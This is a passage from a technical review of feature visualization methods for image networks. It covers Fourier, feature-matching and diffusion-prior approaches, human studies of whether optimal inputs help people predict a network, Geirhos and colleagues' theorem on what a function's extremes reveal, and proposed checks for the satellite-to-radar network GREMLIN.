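For a linear objective with weights $w$, the best phase for each wave is its phase in $w$, but its strength is always $r$, whatever its strength in $w$. A wave that is absent from $w$ has no effect on the objective, yet it stays in the picture at full strength with the phase it had in the seed. The strengths therefore contain no information about the network. Fel and colleagues partly address this with a mask that fades out regions where the gradients stayed small, but the mask cannot remove individual waves.

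Fel and colleagues tested the method on three large classifiers, including two vision transformers. Six other classifiers assigned the intended class to between 48% and 97% of the resulting images, compared with 20% to 64% for the older Fourier method. The researchers also asked 174 people to guess which of two partly covered copies of a photograph would activate a class more strongly. People who had seen images from the new method guessed significantly better than people who had seen images from the older one. People who had seen the older images did not guess significantly better than people who had seen none.

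On one of the transformers, removing the random crops and noise raised the class score from about 5 to 11.7 and moved the images further from real photographs. Keeping the images plausible therefore lowers the activation. Fel and colleagues also warn that some features, including spurious ones, may only show up in images whose waves have unnatural strengths, so the method would hide them.

### Matching the features of real images

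*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) changes the generated image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of a set of reference images, instead of maximizing the activation. The reference images can be, for example, photographs of a class or the image patches that most activate a hidden unit.

The method sorts both sets of values before comparing them. Suppose a channel has the values 3, 0, 9 and 1 at four positions in the generated image, and the sorted reference values are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The sorted values of the generated image are 0, 1, 3 and 9, so the loss pushes the 9 down towards 3 and the 3 down towards 2. A repeated pattern produces high values at too many positions, which raises the loss unless the real images contain the same repetition. But moving the four values to other positions doesn't change the loss. This may help explain why the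 method has trouble with complex spatial arrangements, a weakness that Görgün and colleagues also found in the other methods they tested.

If a hidden unit responds to a bird's beak, for example, matching all the activations would also reproduce irrelevant surroundings, such as the grass behind the bird. Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by its relevance to the unit, which they compute with layer-wise relevance propagation.

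The class pictures are easy to recognize. CLIP, which matches images to captions, named the right class for 66.6% of the pictures made from a ResNet-50, compared with 69.1% of real photographs and 12.9% of pictures made with fixed magnitudes. Participants in a 58-person study also rated the new pictures higher and described them more accurately.

However, the main version of the method doesn't use the class score when it draws a class. The class affects the picture only through the choice of reference photographs, and the matched layers all come before the final one. Replacing the final layer's weights with random numbers would therefore make the classifier useless but leave the picture unchanged. The picture shows how the network encodes photographs of the class, but not which of the encoded features it uses to recognize them.

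### The smallest change to the distribution of images

In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) ask for a whole distribution of images instead of a single one. Let $p(x)$ be the density of natural images, $s(x)$ the activation to explain and $m$ a target level. They look for the density $q$ that stays as close as possible to $p$ while the average activation reaches the target:

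$$\min_{q}\; \mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\Big[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[s(x)] \ge m .$$

The solution gives each natural image a new weight that depends on its activation:

$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)} ,$$

where $Z(\beta)$ makes the total probability one. A higher target requires a larger $\beta$. For a regression output, where no rule fixes how much plausibility to give up for a stronger response, choosing $m$ settles the question. If $s(x)$ is instead the logarithm of a class probability and $\beta = 1$, the formula gives $p(x \mid c)$, the distribution of images in the class.

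In the two-pixel model with $s(x) = w \cdot x$, the solution is a bell curve with the data's covariance $\Sigma$, centred on $\beta\Sigma w = (\beta, 0)$. The average image is therefore the pattern, not the filter. Individual samples vary in signal and brightness as much as the data do, so they look like the data. A search for the peak would return only the average.

The formula also gives a different distribution from keeping all real images with activations above a threshold. Suppose the activation follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 over natural images, and the target average is 2. The formula shifts the whole curve to a mean of 2, with a divergence of 2. Keeping only images with an activation above 1.57 gives the same average, but the divergence is about 2.85 and many of the images lie just above the threshold.

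Nobody knows $p(x)$ exactly, so Zhou and colleagues approximate it with a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from noise and removing a little of it at each step. At every step, their method estimates the finished image, computes the gradient of $s$ at that estimate and shifts the unfinished image accordingly. In the experiments, they switched this guidance off whenever the activation exceeded a preset cap, so the samples follow the formula only approximately.

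They tested the method on DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network. A single hidden unit often responds to several unrelated things, so they trained a second network to describe the activations in terms of separate features, with at most 64 active at each position. They chose 100 of these features at random among those with high activations. They then compared their method with the fixed-magnitude search and with DiffExplainer, which adjusts the text prompt of an image generator, after tuning all three to similar activations. Four people and two AI models rated how clearly each set of four images showed a common concept, on a scale from 1 to 4:

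| Rater | Fixed magnitudes | DiffExplainer | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Person 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Person 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Person 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

All six preferred the new method, but three of the four people rated it less than half a point higher than the fixed-magnitude search. Generating each image took 96 seconds on a high-end graphics processor, twice as long as with fixed magnitudes. The new method's images also scored higher on two automatic measures of image quality, but a diffusion model trained on photographs should do well on these whatever feature it illustrates.

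A single extreme image can mislead. For one feature, the samples at low activations contained the green surface and white lines of a tennis court, often without a ball. At high activations, all the samples contained a ball, but their surroundings varied more.

### The objection that the prior draws the picture

All these methods need some knowledge of real images, and a strong prior might produce a convincing picture regardless of what the network has learned. Fel and colleagues consider it impossible to separate a generator's contribution from that of the network under study. Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, makes this point about regularization in general, which he calls a "pre-interpretation" because it expresses the state of a network in terms of natural images before anyone looks at the result.

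Nguyen and colleagues argue that if an image computed for the "lawn mower" output contains grass, we can be more confident that the network uses the grass. This inference can fail when the prior is strong. Suppose that the amounts of mower and grass in photographs each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and that the network responds only to the mower. Its weights are $w = (1, 0)$. With the correct prior, the optimal input is proportional to

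$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The picture contains a lot of grass, but removing the grass would not change the output. The prior therefore brings back the ambiguity of dataset examples, which computing an image from scratch was supposed to avoid.

A prior can also hide what the network uses. In the earlier example, the fine texture is a hundred times weaker than the coarse shape. If the network gives the texture a hundred times the weight, both contribute equally to the output. But the correct prior keeps the texture at its natural strength relative to the shape, so a person would see only the shape.

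Zhou and colleagues showed that the content of a picture can change completely while a feature's activation stays about the same. They added a term that rewarded similarity to a written description of a great white shark. Across four images, the similarity score rose from 4 to 41, while the activation stayed between 16 and 18. A high activation therefore does not show that the network needs everything in the picture. They present this as an argument against guiding the search with text, but a biased prior could have the same effect.

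The best reply is a control experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, who kept the generator fixed and changed the network. They trained three new networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies of them. For one network they cut the copied photographs into quarters and rearranged the pieces, for another they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the photographs. The generated pictures for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out details, while those for the ordinary classes often looked normal. So the generator does not impose whole objects, natural colours or sharp detail on every picture. But the generator could still have added the grass, because the experiment tested only large changes that affected whole classes of images.

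Nguyen and colleagues also trained a network on only a tenth of ImageNet. It classified 20.2% of new photographs correctly, compared with 57.4% for the fully trained network. Its pictures looked worse but were still recognizable. Picture quality therefore reflects the network's quality to some extent, but a recognizable picture doesn't guarantee that the network is accurate.

Zhou and colleagues kept the diffusion model fixed and compared 100 features with 100 single hidden units. GPT-5.4 judged that 74% of the image sets for features shared a reasonably clear concept, compared with 28% of the sets for units. The prior evidently doesn't make every target look meaningful, although this result relies on one AI rater. When they replaced the diffusion model with one trained only on faces, one measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48 and the other hardly changed. They conclude that any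 explanation should be understood relative to the chosen prior.

Weakening the prior, as Fel and colleagues did, reduces the problem but makes the images somewhat less readable. Offert recommends showing many images instead of one. This would help with the lawn mower if the images were samples from $q_\beta$. Among samples with the same amount of mower, the amount of grass still varies with a standard deviation of 0.6, but the output stays the same. Comparing the samples would therefore show that the network ignores the grass.

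Generating many samples is less useful when the target has no clear visual meaning. Offert describes how Gabriel Goh applied the generator method to a Yahoo network that detects pornography. The images generated for the lowest scores showed hills and streams, which Goh attributed to harmless images in the network's training data. The generator may also have contributed, since it had to produce some image and "not pornography" has no typical appearance.

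### Requirements for satellite images

Clouds have diffuse edges, so a prior made for photographs may not suit them. Brain scans offer a partial comparison. In *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data*, Eitel, Melkonyan and Ritter (2022) used only hand-made regularizers. They added artificial lesions to brain images and trained one network to detect soft-edged round lesions and another to detect sharp-edged squares. The optimal inputs for hidden channels showed a honeycomb of soft-edged circles for the first network and rectangles for the second, so soft edges alone don't prevent a readable result. But the pictures remained ambiguous for a third network, which identified a person's sex from the scan with 92% accuracy. They trained that network on only 1,854 scans, and sex differences in the brain may not have a simple shape that a picture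 could show.

For GREMLIN, the satellite-to-radar network, the easiest constraints to add would be physical ones that keep temperatures in a realistic range and lightning non-negative. A constraint linking the channels would be more useful, because the search would then have to add a cold cloud top wherever it adds lightning. Covariances could express much of this link. The input region behind one output pixel measures 50 by 50 pixels, and GREMLIN's 1,798 training images contain about 45,000 such regions without overlap. That is a small sample for estimating a full covariance matrix over a region's 10,000 values (2,500 pixels in each of four channels). But if the statistics are the same at every position, it is enough to estimate how the four channels vary together at each spatial frequency.

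Fixing the magnitudes would require only the average strength of each wave in each channel. For the infrared channels, the restriction might be too weak to be informative, because waves with the strengths found in clouds look cloudy even with random phases. Programmers use this to draw artificial clouds. For lightning, the restriction would probably fail. A lightning map is zero almost everywhere, with a few sharp spikes that depend on all the waves being aligned. With random phases, the same waves fill the map with weak noise, about half of it negative. The method also doesn't force the phases of different channels to agree, so lightning could appear far from any storm.

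To match feature distributions, we would first have to replace the class with a range of output values. The reference set could be satellite patches where the radar measured, say, 45 to 50 dBZ at the central pixel. The relevance weights are available, since Hilburn and colleagues already applied layer-wise relevance propagation to GREMLIN. We would need these weights for the picture to show what GREMLIN uses rather than just what such storms look like.

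A generator for photographs would be useless because it produces three colour channels, while GREMLIN needs three infrared channels and lightning. The drawing of a thunderstorm with 14 adjustable numbers was in effect a small generator written by hand. A learned generator would need many more satellite images than GREMLIN's training set contains, but they would not need matching radar images, and satellites deliver new scenes every few minutes. The choice of scenes would matter because a generator trained only on severe storms might draw a storm for every target, much as a model trained on faces distorts the pictures of other features.

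The method of Zhou and colleagues would need the same satellite images to train a diffusion model, and the target $m$ could be a reflectivity. But most people can't judge whether an infrared image of a cloud is plausible. For such data, Zhou and colleagues suggest defining the prior over a related quantity that people can read more easily. In their seismology example, the prior would describe the structure of the ground instead of the recorded waves. For GREMLIN, the prior could describe three-dimensional storms from a weather model, and a second program could compute the satellite image of each storm. A meteorologist could then check the winds, ice and rain inside the storm instead of judging the image.

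## How to test whether an optimal input explains the network

A meteorologist may be able to judge whether an optimal input looks natural, but an input can look natural without explaining the network. Two other tests are whether the input helps a person predict the network's response to real data, and whether the network processes it the same way it processes real data. An input can pass some of these three tests and fail others.

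Take the earlier example of a coarse shape that agrees with the label in 90% of photographs and a much fainter texture that always agrees. Suppose that the network uses only the texture. Suppose also that one stray hidden unit raises the class score when it detects a strong checkerboard, which no photograph contains. The network then assigns all of the following images to the class:

| Image | Looks natural | Helps a person predict the network's label for photographs | Activates the units that photographs of the class activate |
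|---|---|---|---|
| The texture alone, amplified five times | no | no | yes |
| The shape with its usual texture | yes | yes, 90% of the time | yes |
| The checkerboard | no | no | no |

The amplified texture accurately shows what the network responds to in photographs, although it looks like static and most people would call it adversarial. It doesn't help a person because the texture is too faint to see in an ordinary photograph. The picture of the shape is the most convincing but also the most misleading, because a person who relied on it would be wrong every time the shape and the texture disagree, which happens in 10% of photographs. The network responds to the checkerboard, but this response plays no part in how it classifies photographs.

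### Whether the picture helps people predict the network

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) measured how well people can predict the activations of hidden channels in GoogLeNet. In each trial, a participant saw two photographs, one that activated a channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the strong one. The participant could also see nine reference images with very high activations and nine with very low ones. These references were either optimal inputs, made with the method of Olah and colleagues, or photographs from the dataset.

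With optimal inputs as references, the ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With photographs they were right 92% of the time, more confident, and 3.7 seconds faster on average. Without any references they did little better than chance. In a second experiment, 23 participants were right 72% of the time with optimal inputs and 91% with photographs. When they saw only a single strongly activating reference, the figures fell to about 65% and 73%. Experts did no better than laypeople. Channels that researchers had picked as especially interpretable were not significantly easier than random ones.

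Photographs might have an unfair advantage here, because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly meant to show how units behave on natural inputs. This is reasonable, but it leaves open whether optimal inputs would better explain how units behave on unusual inputs. A low score also doesn't prove that a picture is inaccurate. Borowski and colleagues ask whether the features a network uses might be imperceptible, like the texture in the example.

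A person can also succeed at this task without knowing what causes the activation. If a channel responds to dogs' eyes, someone who thinks it responds to whole dogs will still pick the right photograph most of the time. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether optimal inputs separate causes from correlations, as Olah and colleagues had claimed. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each. They placed the square where it left the activation lowest in one copy and highest in the other. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. Someone who knew that the channel responds to eyes would pick the copy with the eyes still visible.

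Online participants were right 60% of the time without references and 67% of the time with optimal inputs. They scored between 66% and 67% with photographs, with a mixture of optimal inputs and photographs, and with photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. The experiment therefore found no sign that optimal inputs reveal causes better than photographs do. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the low scores. Choosing the copy in which the main object is least covered, without using any references, gave the right answer 63% of the time. However, a square of fixed size can't always cover exactly the part that matters, and accuracy tended to be higher when the two squares differed more in their effect.

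Both experiments used GoogLeNet, so Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first task with nine networks, collecting more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people. Photographs again helped more than optimal inputs, and people who saw them were right about 80% of the time. Optimal inputs for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 helped significantly more than those for the ordinary ResNet-50. This fits the more readable pictures that Engstrom and colleagues had seen, but photographs still helped far more. Zimmermann and colleagues did not make optimal inputs for vision transformers because they knew of no generally accepted method. They also warn that people's accuracy falls sharply when the two test photographs differ less in activation.

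More recent measurements do not change this picture much. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the 174-person test of the method that fixes the strength of each wave, and adds that people's success also depended on which network they had to predict. The new images helped more than older optimal inputs, but this doesn't show that they would help more than photographs. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), participants either clicked where they expected a feature to appear in a new image or described the feature in words. They saw a visualization of the feature together with heatmaps and the real images that activated it most strongly, so their success can't be credited to any one of these.

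A similar experiment on GREMLIN would need a different design. People don't know beforehand what a hidden channel of GoogLeNet responds to, but a meteorologist can often guess which of two satellite scenes has the stronger radar echo, so the group without references would do well. To measure what the optimal input adds, the test should include pairs of scenes that GREMLIN ranks in the wrong order, because knowledge of the weather leads to the wrong prediction about the network for those pairs.

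### Whether the network processes it like real data

If an optimal input for "cat" explains how a network recognizes cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this on GoogLeNet's class scores, because the class each score stands for is known. They chose ten classes at random and computed ten optimal inputs for each.

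For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations that two images produce. It is 1 if both images put the units in the same order from least to most active, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Let $r_{\text{opt}}$ be the average correlation between optimal inputs and photographs of the same class, $r_{\text{same}}$ the average between two photographs of the same class, and $r_{\text{diff}}$ the average between photographs of different classes. The normalized similarity is

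$$s = \frac{r_{\text{opt}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}} .$$

For example, if the correlations are 0.15, 0.30 and 0.10 in that order, $s$ is 0.25. A value of 1 would mean the optimal inputs resemble photographs of their class as closely as those photographs resemble one another.

In the first two thirds of GoogLeNet's layers, $s$ was close to zero, so an optimal input for "cat" was about as similar to photographs of pizza or aeroplanes as to photographs of cats. The similarity increased in the last third. Some increase there is unsurprising, because the search raises the score that these layers feed into. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimal input may differ from photographs in its edges and textures, which the early layers detect. They consider the mismatch more serious in the middle layers, which respond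 to parts of objects, and suggest that it may be why people learn less from optimal inputs than from photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues checked whether any unusual image would fail such a test by recalculating $r_{\text{same}}$ and $r_{\text{diff}}$ with photographs from a collection that contains none of the ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, pairs of photographs from the same unfamiliar class still produced much more similar activations than pairs of an optimal input and an ImageNet photograph did. Unfamiliar subject matter is therefore not enough to explain the result, though optimal inputs may be much further from ordinary photographs than this collection is.

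The check can pass a misleading image or fail an accurate one. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to grass, in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. An optimal input with a realistic cow on grass would pass, although the cow is irrelevant to the unit. The correlation also gives every unit in a layer the same weight, whether or not the unit affects the output. An image that accurately shows only the texture a network relies on could therefore fail, because it would leave many units for shapes and backgrounds inactive. Weighting the activations by their relevance to the output, as Görgün and colleagues do in their method, could make the check fairer.

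### What the highest point reveals about a function

Even a perfect search returns only a point where the function is highest. Geirhos and colleagues prove how little this reveals about the rest of the function. They consider functions $f$ that take an input of $d$ values between 0 and 1 and return a number between 0 and 1. They assume that the search finds both the lowest and the highest point exactly:

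$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\, x_{\max},\, f_{\min},\, f_{\max}) .$$

A decoder $D$, which can be a person or a program, uses these four items to guess the value of $f$ at every other input. One simple decoder always guesses the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, and so is never wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no decoder can guarantee a smaller error. For every decoder and every function $f$ in a class, the class contains a function $f'$ with $\Phi(f') = \Phi(f)$ and

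$$\max_x \big|f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x)\big| \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2} .$$

This holds for the class of all functions, for neural networks, for neural networks that minimize average error on some data distribution, for piecewise linear functions, and for monotonic functions.

The proof uses pairs of simple functions. Suppose the input is one pixel and the output is lowest, 0, at $x = 0$ and highest, 1, at $x = 1$. One function stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$ and then rises in a straight line to 1. Another rises to 1 by $x = 0.5$ and stays there. At $x = 0.5$ the first function is 0 and the second is 1, so the decoder can't determine whether the output is closer to its highest or its lowest value, and any estimate is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the functions.

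Optimal inputs can be ambiguous even for a linear function of two pixels. The functions $x_1$ and $1 - x_2$ are both highest at $(1, 0)$ and lowest at $(0, 1)$, although the first ignores $x_2$ and the second ignores $x_1$. At $(1, 1)$, the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. The ambiguity arises because the search only requires each pixel to lie between 0 and 1. If the search instead limits the length of the input and allows negative values, the optimal input is proportional to the weights, so it points along $(1, 0)$ for the first function and $(0, -1)$ for the second. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularization could make linear functions predictable in this way.

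Other assumptions about the function give limited help. If it is convex (never curves downwards), the error still cannot be guaranteed to be below a quarter of the range. Knowing a limit on how fast the output can change helps only if the limit is strict. Exact prediction is always possible for constant functions and for linear functions of a single variable, but image networks resemble neither.

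The theorem is compatible with the 82% accuracy of Borowski and colleagues' participants, because people can guess well for some networks. But the highest and lowest points alone don't show whether a particular network is one of them. The proof relies on networks that can be as large as necessary, so it doesn't settle what the extremes reveal about a network of fixed architecture and size, such as GREMLIN with its 47,457 weights. It also doesn't show how often ordinary training produces functions as unhelpful as those in the proof, which Geirhos and colleagues leave as an open problem.

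Geirhos and colleagues also looked for evidence that simpler units are easier to understand. For 84 units of GoogLeNet, they started searches from real photographs and measured the angle between the gradients at successive steps. Participants in a 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues were somewhat more accurate on units whose gradients turned less at the very beginning of the search, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between angle and accuracy. But accuracy was not significantly related to how far the whole search path strayed from a straight line, and Geirhos and colleagues regard the evidence as preliminary.

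Someone with access to a network can change it so that its optimal inputs are misleading while its behaviour on real data stays almost the same.

### Checks for regression and image-output networks

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimal inputs to explore rather than to confirm a claim, and their poster on the work mentions generating hypotheses as a suitable use. The theorem applies to someone who sees only the extremes, but an analyst normally also has the network and the data and can test a hypothesis on them.

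The analyst can first repeat the search from zeros, several noise images and several real examples. In searches on storm classifiers, the result depended on the seed, while searches on models of mouse and monkey neurons mostly gave similar results across seeds. Running the same search on a copy of the network with random weights shows what the regularizer produces by itself. For an image-to-image network, the analyst can also repeat the search for neighbouring output pixels. Any difference between the pictures beyond a shift would show how much of each one comes from the pooling grid.

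The analyst can also compare the optimal input with the real examples that produce the highest outputs. These examples are easy to find for an image-to-image network because a single forward pass gives an output at every pixel. GREMLIN's 1,798 training images contain almost 118 million output pixels. If an optimal input produces a reflectivity far above the network's output at any of these pixels, nobody has checked the network's estimates for inputs like it. If the values are similar, the analyst can look for what the optimal input and the strongest real scenes have in common. The measured radar images also show which of those scenes had strong echoes and which ones the network overestimated. Researchers have already made this kind of comparison for regression networks that model mouse and monkey neurons.

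It also helps to look at what else the optimal input activates. Reinbold and Westermann (2020), in *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks*, point out that an input made for one feature usually activates many others. An image of stripes might activate a stripe detector and a cross detector equally, although crosses would activate the cross detector more. They therefore propose finding the objective that a given image fits best. At a maximum, the gradient of the objective is zero, so they look for the combination of features whose gradient at that image is closest to zero. In a weather model, the optimal input for one region's temperature may also change the pressure and wind across a hemisphere, in which case its pattern might not be specific to that temperature.

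To check how typical the hidden activations are, we need a substitute for the class. For GREMLIN, we could set a target of 45 dBZ and compare the optimal input with real patches for which the network estimates 43 to 47 dBZ. Patches with much lower estimates would provide $r_{\text{diff}}$. This works only if patches with similar estimates have more similar activations than patches with different estimates. If the two baselines are almost equal, the denominator of $s$ is close to zero and the result is meaningless. Geirhos and colleagues left out layers where the difference was below 0.01. A network that estimates distance could have this problem in many layers, because a wall and a tree at eight metres may have little in common.

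Rank correlation also ignores the size of the activations. If an optimal input made every unit ten times as active as a real patch does, the correlation would still be 1. Comparing the sorted activations of each channel, as Görgün and colleagues do, would reveal the difference, and a small shift in a storm's position would have little effect on the result. But their method already matches the sorted activations during the search, so its pictures would need a test on layers the search did not use. Geirhos and colleagues ran their check only on GoogLeNet, and it is unclear whether anyone has applied it to a network that outputs an image.

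The most direct check is to test the suspected pattern in real inputs. The search over storm shapes suggested that GREMLIN responds strongly to a small, cold dome near the rim of a sharp-edged anvil. We could blur the edges in real storms, or move the dome to the centre, and see whether GREMLIN's estimates fall. An edited storm may itself be unusual, so we should also compare unedited storms that are equally cold but differ in how sharp their edges are. Researchers have already done parts of this check on networks that output images. Hilburn and colleagues removed the lightning from a real scene, and Vonich and Hakim removed the fine detail from their optimized changes to the weather.

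The same approach works for a pattern that nobody can recognize. We can add a faint copy of a noise-like optimal input to many real scenes and measure how much the output rises. We can also estimate how much of the pattern each unaltered scene already contains, by multiplying the scene and the pattern pixel by pixel and adding up the products. If adding the pattern raises the output but the amounts already in the scenes don't predict it, the pattern is probably like the checkerboard, which affects the network but plays little part in how it handles real data. If those amounts do predict the output, the pattern may be like the texture. In the two-pixel model, the optimal input $(0.71, -0.71)$ looks nothing like the signal, but it gives the sum $0.71\,(x_1 - x_2)$, which is exactly proportional to the output.
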